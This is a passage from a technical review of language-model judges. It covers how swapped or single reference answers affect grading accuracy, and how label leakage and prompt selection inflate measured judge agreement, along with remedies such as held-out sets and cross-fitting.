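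The effect was largest for random swaps on SciQ. The last two columns show how often the judges gave the required verdict on each kind of response when the reference was wrong:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the matching false response | Rejects the true response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47% | 23% |
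| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32% | 81% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18% | 91% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 92% |

GPT-4o was too strict, rejecting 86% of the responses that matched the swapped reference. Lee and colleagues describe this as the typical failure, but the same fault made the small Qwen reasoning model too lenient. It accepted most responses that matched the reference, and also 76% of the true responses that contradicted it.

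Plausible swaps caused smaller losses. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, and GPT-5's from 99.4% to 98.1%.

### Prior knowledge as the cause

Lee and colleagues blame the judge's prior knowledge, the facts it learned in training. They give several pieces of evidence.

They first took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow the grading instructions with an altered reference, as long as it matched their own answer.

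Replacing a person's name with a famous one, such as Elizabeth II, caused a larger loss than replacing it with an obscure one. A judge has enough information to reject Elizabeth II as the winner of a goalkeeping award, but it may have none about an obscure person. On FreshQA, judges followed swapped references more readily for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change, presumably because they were less confident about the changing facts.

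These results support the explanation, but the first one also limits it. When a judge's answer differed from the original reference, the original reference, rather than the swapped one, conflicted with its belief. If any conflict were enough to make a judge ignore a reference, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference than with the swapped one, but the two accuracies were nearly the same. Judges evidently can set a belief aside when they hold it weakly or when the reference is a reasonable alternative. One of GPT-4o's disagreements, for instance, was over whether to call the separation of church and state "separationism" or "secularism".

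Many random swaps were absurd, which may have affected the judges separately from the conflict with their knowledge. All 13 judges rejected the plausible swaps as answers to the questions, so those references also conflicted with their knowledge, but the judges followed them much more often than the random ones. A judge that sees a stranger named as the best goalkeeper may treat the reference as a mistake in the dataset. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to random swaps conflicting more strongly with prior knowledge, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

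Whether a judge should follow a reference that contradicts its own belief depends on why the two differ. If a fact has changed since the judge's training, or if a test deliberately uses invented facts, the judge should follow the reference. If the reference is one of the 15 faulty ones in MT-Bench, a judge that overrules it gives a better verdict. A judge can't do both unless it can distinguish these cases. The FreshQA results are somewhat reassuring because the judges were most willing to follow the reference on quickly changing facts, and out-of-date knowledge is the most likely cause of a genuine conflict.

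### A fundamental limit?

Lee and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation of current judges, partly because larger models did no better. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the loss on SciQ with random swaps even grew with size, from 42.3 points at 7B to 49.3 at 32B and 57.6 at 72B.

Their own results for reasoning models contradict the claim. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ with random swaps, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Training a model to reason evidently helps but isn't enough by itself. The reasoning version of the 4B model still lost 40.0 points on that test, against 44.3 for the ordinary version, though on PopQA it lost only 3.4, against 11.9.

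The failure therefore depends on the model, and it was nearly absent in GPT-5 in 2025. A developer who uses GPT-4o or a small open-weight model as a judge still has to account for it. Newer models may also fail to follow the prompt in other settings, since the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested often failed to apply safety policies that contradicted what they had learned.

### Stricter instructions and labelled examples as remedies

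Lee and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points under each prompt:

| Dataset and swap | Standard prompt | Stricter instructions | Labelled examples with swapped references | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, majority of several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
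| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The stricter instructions warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to grade by the reference alone. They reduced the loss from random swaps by 30% to 40% but had little effect on the loss from plausible swaps.

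Labelled examples helped less, reducing the loss from random swaps by 1 to 4 points on three datasets and slightly increasing it on SciQ. With plausible swaps, they made the judge worse on all four datasets. The examples of correct responses all used the goalkeeper question, with Buffon, Joyce John II and Lehmann in turn as the reference. They showed that a response naming Joyce John II is correct if the reference names him too, but GPT-4o mostly failed to apply this to other questions. More varied examples might have worked better. The standard prompt already contained examples about the names of Barack Obama's children, so the experiment tested the effect of changing the examples, not adding them.

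Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from plausible swaps on every dataset but increased the loss from random swaps on three of the four. In one case the swapped reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the right answer was Shere Khan and that the reference was wrong, so it rejected a response that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases in which reasoning had changed the required verdict to the wrong one, and found that GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge in all of them. Because the sample included only such cases, it doesn't show how often reasoning does harm.

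The wording of the grading prompt had a large effect. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o lost 74.3 points using another published prompt, compared with 48.7 using the standard one. The standard prompt asks whether a response is "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT", which could mean either that it agrees with the reference or that it is true. Asking whether the response matches the reference might remove this ambiguity. However, Lee and colleagues did not test that change, and neutral labels had mixed results with safety policies.

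Before grading begins, a developer can also have the judge answer every question without seeing the reference, then have people review the questions where the two answers differ. These will include many of the questions with faulty references, as well as those with correct references that the judge is most likely to ignore. The check will miss errors that the judge and the reference share, so it works poorly when the judge model also wrote the references.

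## Reference answers where many answers are acceptable

A judge can use a reference answer to check a response that gives a boiling point or the amount a company owes. But a news article has many good summaries, and the reference is only one of them, so a response that differs from it may be wrong or may be another good summary.

*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) gives the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," which leaves unclear whose proposal it was. If the target language forces a choice, the reference may make the proposal Mohan's, and a judge that treats the reference as the standard will mark down an equally faithful translation that makes it Ravi's.

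One 2026 study found that references made judges better at choosing between two responses, including summaries. But another study from that year found that a reference summary led a judge to label correct sentences as false.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, argue that earlier prompts gained little from references because they gave the judge a reference without explaining how to use it. They tested new prompts on 1,385 pairs of responses in which people had picked the better one. The pairs came from five datasets:

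- LLMBar-Natural and LLMBar-Adversarial test whether a judge notices that a response has strayed from its instruction. In the adversarial set, the worse response looks more attractive.
- MT-Bench contains chatbot conversations.
- InstruSum asks for summaries with a particular length, style or focus.
- HREF covers a range of everyday tasks, such as rewriting a text or extracting facts from it.

Eleven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters served as judges and saw each pair in both orders. GPT-4o wrote the references. Shi and colleagues compared three main prompts of their own:

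- **Ref-Free** has no reference. The judge should prefer the response that follows the instruction precisely, has its facts right and is brief.
- **RefEval** adds a reference and calls it effective and factually correct. The judge should check each response's facts against it, consider how closely each response matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it.
- **RefMatch** asks which response is more similar to the reference. The judge should first work out which parts of the reference are essential to the instruction, and should ignore shared words or formatting if a response doesn't do what the instruction asks.

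They also ran two older pairs of prompts, which came with LLMBar and HREF. These are the average accuracies of the 11 judges:

| Prompt | Reference | All five datasets | Summaries only (InstruSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | No | 72.3% | 70.2% |
| LLMBar | Yes | 74.0% | 70.7% |
| HREF | No | 72.5% | 70.8% |
| HREF | Yes | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Ref-Free | No | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% | 72.9% |
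| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% | 74.5% |

Adding a reference raised accuracy by 1.7 points with the LLMBar prompt and 2.3 with the HREF prompt, while RefEval scored 5.4 points above Ref-Free. Shi and colleagues' headline gain of 6.8 points compares RefEval with the LLMBar prompt, which differs from RefEval in more than the use of a reference. On summaries, the older prompts gained almost nothing from a reference, while RefEval gained 3.5 points.

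The argument about earlier prompts fits the LLMBar prompt, which labels the reference as the output of a strong AI assistant and adds no advice. It fits the HREF prompt less well, because that prompt directs the judge to compare each response with the reference on instruction-following, natural language and factual accuracy. The HREF prompt still gained only 2.3 points, so having some instructions about the reference is evidently not enough for a large gain.

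Shi and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the LLMBar rules almost unchanged but labels the reference "ground-truth" and instructs the judge to use it to understand what a successful answer looks like. This variant reached 75.2%, only 1.2 points more than the LLMBar prompt with a bare reference. The rest of RefEval's advantage must come from its more specific advice or its other criteria. Adding a reference to Ref-Free without any advice would separate these two effects, but Shi and colleagues did not include that prompt.

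The MT-Bench results are another reason for caution. RefEval beat Ref-Free by 76.7% to 70.9%, but the HREF prompt reached 76.5% without a reference, so most of the apparent gain comes from comparing RefEval with a weak baseline. Shi and colleagues also focused on RefEval and RefMatch because these prompts had performed well, apparently on the same datasets, so the prompts' scores may be slightly too high.

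### Which judges gain

RefEval helped the weaker judges most. It raised Mistral 7B's score from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 71.8% to 79.4%, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen 2.5 14B's score fell from 83.3% to 82.4%.

GPT-4o's own references raised its overall accuracy as a judge only slightly, from 86.8% without them (Ref-Free) to 87.6% with them (RefEval). On summaries, its accuracy was 81.0% without a reference and 80.7% with one. RefMatch, which tells the judge to look for similarity to the reference, lowered overall accuracy to 84.6%, so that instruction may make a strong judge worse.

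Better references might still help strong judges. An expert revised GPT-4o's references for 23 of the 319 adversarial items without seeing the responses or the human verdicts. GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole set then rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But Shi and colleagues had picked those 23 items because GPT-4o had misjudged them, so its score on them could hardly fall. GPT-4.1's rise from 86.7% to 88.6% is better evidence, though the two models may well make many of the same mistakes.

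The study mainly aimed to train models using their own verdicts as the training signal. Training with reference-guided verdicts produced better models than training with reference-free verdicts, but for one of the two models the advantage was smaller on creative tasks than on coding and mathematics. This is indirect evidence about judging, because other language models scored the results.

### Tasks with more room for choice

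Shi and colleagues left brainstorming and open questions out of their HREF data, partly because they considered these tasks more subjective. A single reference should be least representative on such tasks. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, had included them when they built the dataset. Their judges chose between two responses with and without a response written by a person. These are the rates of agreement with human raters, without and with the reference:

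| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 54.8 → 63.1 | 63.6 → 67.8 | 64.8 → 73.0 |
| Original writing, such as a poem | 66.6 → 65.6 | 63.9 → 63.1 | 64.1 → 70.3 |
| Summaries | 53.3 → 59.0 | 61.9 → 64.4 | 68.0 → 66.9 |
| Questions without a supplied text | 49.1 → 53.3 | 57.1 → 58.8 | 58.5 → 55.3 |
| Brainstorming | 60.0 → 60.1 | 65.5 → 65.5 | 65.3 → 62.5 |

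All three judges gained clearly on questions about a supplied text, where the answer is usually fixed, but none gained on brainstorming. Results on the other tasks varied by judge, and with an average of about 160 comparisons per task, differences of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence. The human raters hadn't seen the references, so the gains can't come from raters and judge relying on the same text, which could partly explain the gains in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment.

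Whether a reference helps can also depend on the prompt. *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark for open-ended writing, compared judges' scores for whole systems with and without a reference. For a Gemini judge, adding the reference lowered the correlation from 0.697 to 0.160 with a basic prompt but raised it from 0.423 to 0.716 with a rubric. For a DeepSeek judge, the reference raised the correlation with both prompts. The correlations apparently cover only nine systems, so misplacing a few could change them greatly.

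### A reference beside the article

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge to find errors instead of choosing between responses. They used FRANK, a collection of news summaries with human labels for factual errors in each sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash read 310 summaries, with 320 faulty sentences and 312 correct ones, and listed the errors in each summary three times. An error counted if it appeared in any of the three lists. A small language model then matched the listed errors to sentences.

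The main measure was balanced accuracy, here the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are really faulty. (The 95% in the table follows from the other published figures.)

| Judge sees the summary and | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
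|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| A reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.579 |

Giving the judge the article raised its precision by 0.195, but adding the reference removed 0.160 (82%) of that gain. The reference made the judge too strict. It wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences when it had both texts, compared with 31% when it had only the article. Without the article, the reference made little difference.

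Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the many true statements that a reference leaves out. Suppose an article reports a flood and the closure of two schools, but the reference mentions only the flood. A judge that checks a correct sentence about the schools against the reference will find no support for it. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that judges rely more on the reference than on the article because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this.

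The reference answer helped on HaluEval QA, where each question has one correct answer. Gemini judged 500 pairs of correct and false answers. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 with the reference answer. Adding the reference to the passage raised balanced accuracy by 0.051 over the passage alone. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. Comparing only the false answers is fairer, and the judge caught slightly more of them with the reference (88.2%) than with the passage (85.0%).

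The 0.645 may make the benefit look larger than it is. When the judge saw only the answer, without the question, it reached 0.790. Kumar and colleagues think the question prompted the judge to form its own answer, which it then used as a reference. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this explanation remains a guess.

Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, wrote down their predictions before running most of the experiments. They tested 81 of the predictions' 83 parts, and only 32 met the threshold they had set. Both predictions about references on FRANK succeeded, but neither was fully blind. Kumar and colleagues had already seen results without a reference when they made the first, and results with the reference alone when they made the second. The dated records of the predictions are in a private repository, so outsiders can't check them. Two repeat runs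 gave almost the same scores on FRANK, which supports the result better than the predictions do. The HaluEval comparison was exploratory, but two further runs reproduced it.

### Why the two studies disagree

The number of acceptable answers partly explains when reference answers help. Lyu and colleagues tested this most directly, using the same judges and prompts on every task, and found the most consistent gains where the answer was usually fixed. Kumar and colleagues' results on FRANK and HaluEval fit this pattern, though those experiments also differed in the form of the verdict and how they combined the three runs. But references also helped Shi and colleagues' judges on summaries, and *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) found that they significantly improved language-model judges of translation, although most sentences have many good translations. Summaries in InstruSum may vary less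 than those in FRANK, because two summaries with the same required length and focus will have more in common than two unrestricted ones. No experiment has changed how much the summaries can vary while keeping the articles the same.

The question the judge is asked may matter more. A judge asked to find errors can count any detail missing from the reference as a fault. If it instead compares two summaries that both mention the closed schools, it will penalize both for that and can still pick the better one.

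Shi and colleagues came close to testing whether references make individual verdicts too strict when they had judges score each response separately from 1 to 5. Replacing a simpler prompt that had no reference with a reference-guided one raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% overall and from 60.8% to 67.4% on summaries. But they used the scores only to see which response in a pair scored higher, and a judge that is equally strict towards both would still rank them the same way, so the experiment can't show whether the individual verdicts were too strict. Having judges both compare the same summaries and give a verdict on each one would test the explanation properly.

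Instructions about the reference are also a plausible cause, but no experiment has tested them on FRANK. Kumar and colleagues changed only the added material between conditions, and they share their prompts only on request, so it isn't publicly known what the judge read about the reference's role. RefEval's advice might make matters worse on FRANK, because it discourages content beyond the reference and so would penalize the sentence about the schools. A better instruction would be to check each sentence against the article and treat the reference only as an example of a good summary. Gain and colleagues recommend much the same for translation, with the source as the authority and the reference as supporting evidence.

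A judge might not follow such an instruction. Lee and colleagues found that stricter wording only partly changed how judges used references on factual questions, though they note that their findings may not apply to summaries.

Access to the source is the only one of the four differences that Kumar and colleagues varied directly alongside the reference. Adding the reference lowered balanced accuracy by 0.151 when the judge had the article and by 0.013 when it didn't, so the reference did more harm when the judge had better evidence to rely on. This doesn't explain why Shi and colleagues found a benefit. Their judges presumably had the articles too, since the instructions in InstruSum are much longer than those in the other datasets.

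Some translation metrics also rely heavily on the reference even when they have the source, while others rely on it less. Gain and colleagues tested three such metrics, which are models trained to score translations rather than prompted judges. They kept a good translation fixed and replaced either its source or its reference with an unrelated text. Replacing the reference lowered COMET's score about ten times as much as replacing the source. The ratio was only 1.5 for XCOMET-XXL, and the two changes had about equal effects on MetricX's scores for translations out of English.

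Several references can represent more of the good answers than one can, but they gave Shi and colleagues' judges little or no gain in accuracy. A majority vote over repeated comparisons of each pair, each using a reference from a different leading model, raised RefEval's accuracy from 78.2% to 78.9% on four datasets and from 74.5% to 75.6% on summaries. With three references in one prompt, judges were less accurate than RefMatch with a single reference, which scored 77.0%. Accuracy was 76.2% when the judge considered overall similarity to all three references and 74.8% when it looked for the best match to any one of them. The small gain from voting may have come from combining several verdicts rather than from the variety of the references.

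## How leakage biases measured agreement

A judge's gain from a rubric, an example or a reference answer is the difference between two measured agreement scores. Leakage can create such a difference even when the judge hasn't improved. How the labels used for scoring reached the judge determines how large the error is and which claim it undermines.

### Five routes to the judge

| What the judge or its developer has already used | What the measured agreement still supports | What it no longer supports |
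|---|---|---|
| The scored response itself, with its label | Nothing beyond that response | Agreement on any new response |
| Another response to the same question | Agreement on new systems' answers to the same questions | Agreement on new questions |
| Other labels from the same rater | Agreement with that rater | Agreement with people in general |
| The scored labels, to choose between prompts | That the chosen prompt did best on these responses | The size of its agreement, or of its gain, on new responses |
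| The published dataset, in the judge model's training | Agreement on that dataset | Agreement on fresh data |

Sharing questions between the examples and the scored responses is harmless for some purposes. A developer who puts the same 80 questions to every new chatbot wants to know how well the judge will grade new answers to those questions, so they can use old answers as examples. The Specialist translation judge, described in the next section, does this on purpose. But a developer who uses the judge to grade conversations with real users gets new questions every day, so the same test would overstate the judge's agreement on those conversations.

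Labels from a single rater can mislead in a similar way. The examples can teach the judge that rater's habits, such as never giving the top score. If the same rater also labelled the test responses, the measured gain in agreement is real for that rater but may not extend to others.

Leakage through a model's training data is the hardest kind to detect. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call it the Test Set Leak and list it among recurring mistakes in using language models to evaluate search engines. If a model has memorised a dataset's human labels, it will seem to share people's judgment. Splitting the dataset doesn't help, because the model may have seen all of it. Dietz and colleagues recommend collecting human labels on new topics and checking whether agreement drops. They also want a trusted organisation to keep some topics hidden, since most developers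 don't disclose their training data. A drop could have other causes, such as harder topics or stricter raters. A second judge model whose training ended before the dataset appeared would be a useful control.

Memorised labels should distort a comparison of two prompts less than they distort either prompt's score, because the same model sees both prompts. They could still hide a real improvement, since a better rubric can raise agreement only slightly if the judge has already memorised the labels.

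Dietz and colleagues also warn that researchers usually test judges on old systems, although the purpose of a judge is to grade future ones. They demonstrate the problem with the top 60 entries in a 2024 competition for search systems. A judge called Umbrela ranked these entries much as people did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84. Dietz and colleagues then re-ordered every system's results by Umbrela's grades, as a developer who builds the judge into a search engine might do. The tau fell to 0.63 overall and to 0.44 among the top 20. Twelve of the altered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on people's grades. This is an extreme case, because the judge's verdicts had leaked into the systems. Still, agreement on the original systems poorly predicted agreement on the altered ones, even though the questions and the judge were the same.

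### Copied labels

Suppose that a developer has 40 labelled responses, puts 8 of them into the prompt as examples and then scores the judge on all 40. The judge's true agreement with people is 0.80. If it copies the labels it was shown, it gets those 8 right and, on average, 80% of the other 32:

(8 + 0.80 × 32) / 40 = 0.84

More generally, if *a* is the true agreement and *f* is the share of scored responses with copied labels, measured agreement is

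*a* + *f* (1 − *a*)

The prompt therefore seems to raise agreement by 4 points even if the judge learned nothing from the examples. By comparison, van den Burg and colleagues found an average gain of only about 1 point for their two judges that improved. Copying also raises the scores of worse judges more. A judge with a true agreement of 0.60 would score 0.68, so the gap between it and the better judge would shrink from 20 points to 16. Cohen's kappa rises by the same formula if chance agreement stays the same. In the first section's worked example, it would rise from 0.58 to 0.67.

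Scoring only the other 32 responses removes this error. The error is small anyway when the labelled set is large and the examples are few.

Retrieval is more dangerous because a program that retrieves the most similar labelled response will find the one being judged if it is in the pool. Then *f* is 1, and measured agreement can approach 1 however poor the judge is. The program has to exclude the response being judged and any duplicates. Agreement far above the rate at which people agree with one another is a warning sign of leakage.

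### Choosing the best of several prompts

Selection inflates measured agreement even when no labelled response enters the prompt. Suppose that a developer writes 20 prompts, scores them all on the same 100 labelled responses and reports the best result. Suppose also that the prompts are equally good, with a true agreement of 0.80. The standard error of each measured agreement is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

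so a typical score is a few points too high or too low. The developer reports the highest. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so the best prompt will appear 1.87 × 0.04 = 0.075, or about 7.5 points, better than it is.

That figure assumes that the prompts' errors are independent. Prompts for the same judge tend to fail on the same difficult responses, and a lucky sample raises all their scores together without making any of them stand out. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, *K* the number of prompts, *n* the number of labels and *m* the average largest value of *K* standard normal draws, then

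overstatement ≈ *m* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*) × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, the last factor is one half and the overstatement is about 3.7 points. At this correlation, exactly one of any two prompts is right on about 8 of the 100 responses, which a developer can check from the verdicts. These are the overstatements, in percentage points, for other numbers of prompts and labels:

| Prompts tried | 50 labels, independent / correlated | 100 labels | 400 labels |
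|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 / 3.3 | 4.7 / 2.3 | 2.3 / 1.2 |
| 20 | 10.6 / 5.3 | 7.5 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| 100 | 14.2 / 7.1 | 10.0 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 2.5 |

The number of prompts has to include the discarded ones, which developers easily forget to count. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) provides code that records each prompt with its model settings and scores.

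Hu and Tang (2026) derive a more general version of this formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The formula here assumes normally distributed errors, the same correlation between every pair of prompts, and labelled responses that were sampled at random and not used to write the prompts. Hu and Tang's version also allows the prompts to differ in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. If the true agreements of the 20 correlated prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's measured agreement will be about 5.3 points above the average prompt's true agreement, and half of that lead will be real.

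A developer who tries one change at a time and keeps whatever scores better faces the same problem. If a new prompt is truly 4 points worse and the measured difference has a standard error of 4 points, the new prompt will score higher about one time in six. In those cases, the measured gain will average about 2 points.

### Measured selection bias

Hu and Tang measured how much choosing an instruction by its score on a set of items inflates that score. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 other items. The score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy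 on the 600 items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

In the first round, before the program had reused any items, the measured gain of the accepted instructions was too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items. Hu and Tang's full formula, which uses a pilot run to estimate how good rewrites usually are, predicts 9.0, but its predictions for individual tasks were off by several points. GEPA, an established prompt-tuning program, had the same problem. With 16 selection items, it reported a gain of 18.8 points on the bank queries when the real gain was 1.2. These instructions were for doing a task rather than judging one, but the same bias should affect judges, because a judge's agreement with human labels is the same kind of proportion as a model's accuracy.

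Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found a smaller effect on mathematics and law questions from MMLU Pro. When they used the same items to choose the best prompt and to score it, its score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points. But the reference value is an average over all the shortlisted prompts, not the best prompt's true accuracy, and a prompt with 10 points more accuracy gets only about 10% more weight in it. Much of the excess is therefore probably the best prompt's real advantage over the others.

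Zhang and colleagues also chose the best prompt using half of the items, scored it on the other half, and averaged the scores over ten such splits. This lowered the excess by only 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is a better estimate of how much reusing the items contributed. The effect was probably small because their program chose only once from a finished shortlist, using items that the search had not used. Hu and Tang's program, by contrast, reused a few items for up to 20 rounds.

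Choosing a prompt on labelled data can still find a good one. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) selected prompts by their accuracy on a small training set. On separate test questions in school mathematics, their best prompt solved 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the instruction "Let's think step by step." Selection biases the score on the data used to choose the prompt, so a developer can keep the winning prompt and measure it again on other labels.

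### Separate sets and grouped splits

The simplest protection is to divide the labelled responses into three sets before writing the prompt:

1. The example pool supplies any labelled examples that appear in the prompt.
2. The development set is for comparing prompts and choosing one.
3. The test set stays closed until the developer has fixed the prompt, and then scores it once.

The test score is unbiased, but a small test set makes it imprecise. With 50 responses and a true agreement of 0.80, the 95% margin of error is

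1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.11

or about 11 points either way. A margin of 5 points takes about 250 labels. Two prompts scored on the same responses can be compared more precisely, because they share most of their errors. If exactly one of them is right on 8% of responses, the margin for the difference is about 8 points with 50 labels. That is still too wide to confirm a gain of 4 points.

For a single project, a score from a small test set may be no more accurate than the development score. In the example with 20 correlated prompts, the winner's score on the 100 development labels has a typical error of about 5.2 points, the root sum of squares of 3.7 points of bias and 3.6 points of sampling noise. An unbiased score from 50 new labels has a typical error of 5.7 points. But development scores are too high on average, so across many projects they will exaggerate the benefit of tuning,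 while the errors in test scores tend to cancel out.

The benefit of new labels is clearer after heavier selection. Hu and Tang took the first and latest instructions from their 16-item runs and rescored them on 64 unused items, which reduced the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

Random assignment to the three sets prevents copied labels but leaves the other overlaps in place. The split has to match the claim:

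- For agreement on new questions, all responses to a question go into the same set.
- For agreement on new systems that answer old questions, all responses from a system go into the same set, while the questions can appear in every set.
- For agreement with other people, the test labels come from raters who labelled none of the examples or development responses.

A claim about new systems answering new questions requires holding out both questions and systems, which wastes data. If the developer holds out half of each, only a quarter of the responses combine a new question with a new system. Another quarter can go into the prompt or the development set, and the remaining half is unusable because each response pairs a new question with an old system or an old question with a new system.

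Several responses to one question also provide less information than the same number of responses to different questions. Suppose that the 50 test responses cover only 10 questions, with five responses to each, and that the judge's successes on responses to the same question have a correlation of 0.25. The margin of error then grows from 11 points to about 16.

### Leave-one-out prompting

A developer who has very few labels and doesn't want to set any aside for testing can use leave-one-out prompting. With 20 labelled responses, the developer removes one, puts the other 19 into the prompt as examples, has the judge grade the removed one, and repeats this for all 20. The judge never sees the label it has to predict. If several responses answer the same question and the developer wants to claim that the measured agreement holds for new questions, the developer has to remove all the responses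 to a question together.

Leave-one-out selection works less well for choosing a prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested it on nine models that had to complete facts, such as a person's place of birth. For each of 41 types of fact, they used five labelled examples to choose among about 12 prompts. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, which they identified using many more labels, and achieved only 20% to 40% of the possible improvement over an average prompt. For GPT-3, the largest model, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

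Part of the shortfall may be selection bias, since Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompts on the same items they used to measure those prompts' accuracy. The models are also old, and current judges may be less sensitive to wording. But five labelled examples are hardly enough to distinguish between a dozen similar prompts, whatever the model.

Perez and colleagues also object to calling a method "few-shot" when its developers tuned the prompt on a large labelled set. By that standard, if a developer puts three labelled examples in a judge's prompt and uses 200 more labels to choose that prompt, the judge has used 203 labels. To be fair, it should be compared with other ways of using 203 labels, such as putting many more of them in the prompt.

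Leave-one-out prompting doesn't remove selection bias. If a developer tries 20 prompts this way and reports the highest score, that score is still too high.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting can remove both errors by repeating the choice of prompt as well as the scoring. With 100 labels, it works like this:

1. Divide the labelled responses into five groups of 20, keeping together any that the claim requires.
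2. Set one group aside, and use the other 80 to choose the examples, the wording and the final prompt.
3. Score that prompt on the 20 responses in the missing group.
4. Repeat for the other four groups, and average the five scores.

Every label is used for both tuning and testing, but no prompt is scored on labels used to tune it. The margin of error is roughly 8 points, compared with 18 for a single test set of 20 labels. The calculation treats the five scores as independent, which isn't quite right because the prompts share most of their tuning labels.

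The result describes the tuning procedure, since the five rounds may produce five different prompts and the developer will probably deploy a sixth, tuned on all 100 labels. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the prompt that happened to win from the performance to expect from the procedure that chose it. The expected performance is more useful to a developer who retunes a judge for every new task.

Cross-fitting requires five rounds of tuning and works best when a program does the tuning. A person who has read all 100 labels can't forget them before writing the second prompt, so leakage would affect the later scores.

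For confidence intervals, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) assumes that the predictors from different rounds become nearly identical as the number of labels grows. Prompt selection may break this assumption, because a few different labels can change which prompt is selected. If the five prompts give noticeably different verdicts, the calculated interval is unreliable.

### Reusing a test set

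A test set stops protecting against leakage once its results influence the prompt. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how badly reusing a test set can mislead. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could expect to be right more than half the time on new items.

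They then kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and held-out sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh items. A developer who edits a judge's prompt clause by clause and keeps each edit that improves agreement on the test set is making the same mistake on a smaller scale.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the held-out labels. For a judge, it would work as follows:

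1. The developer scores a new prompt on the development set and submits it.
2. The program scores the prompt on the held-out set and compares the two agreements.
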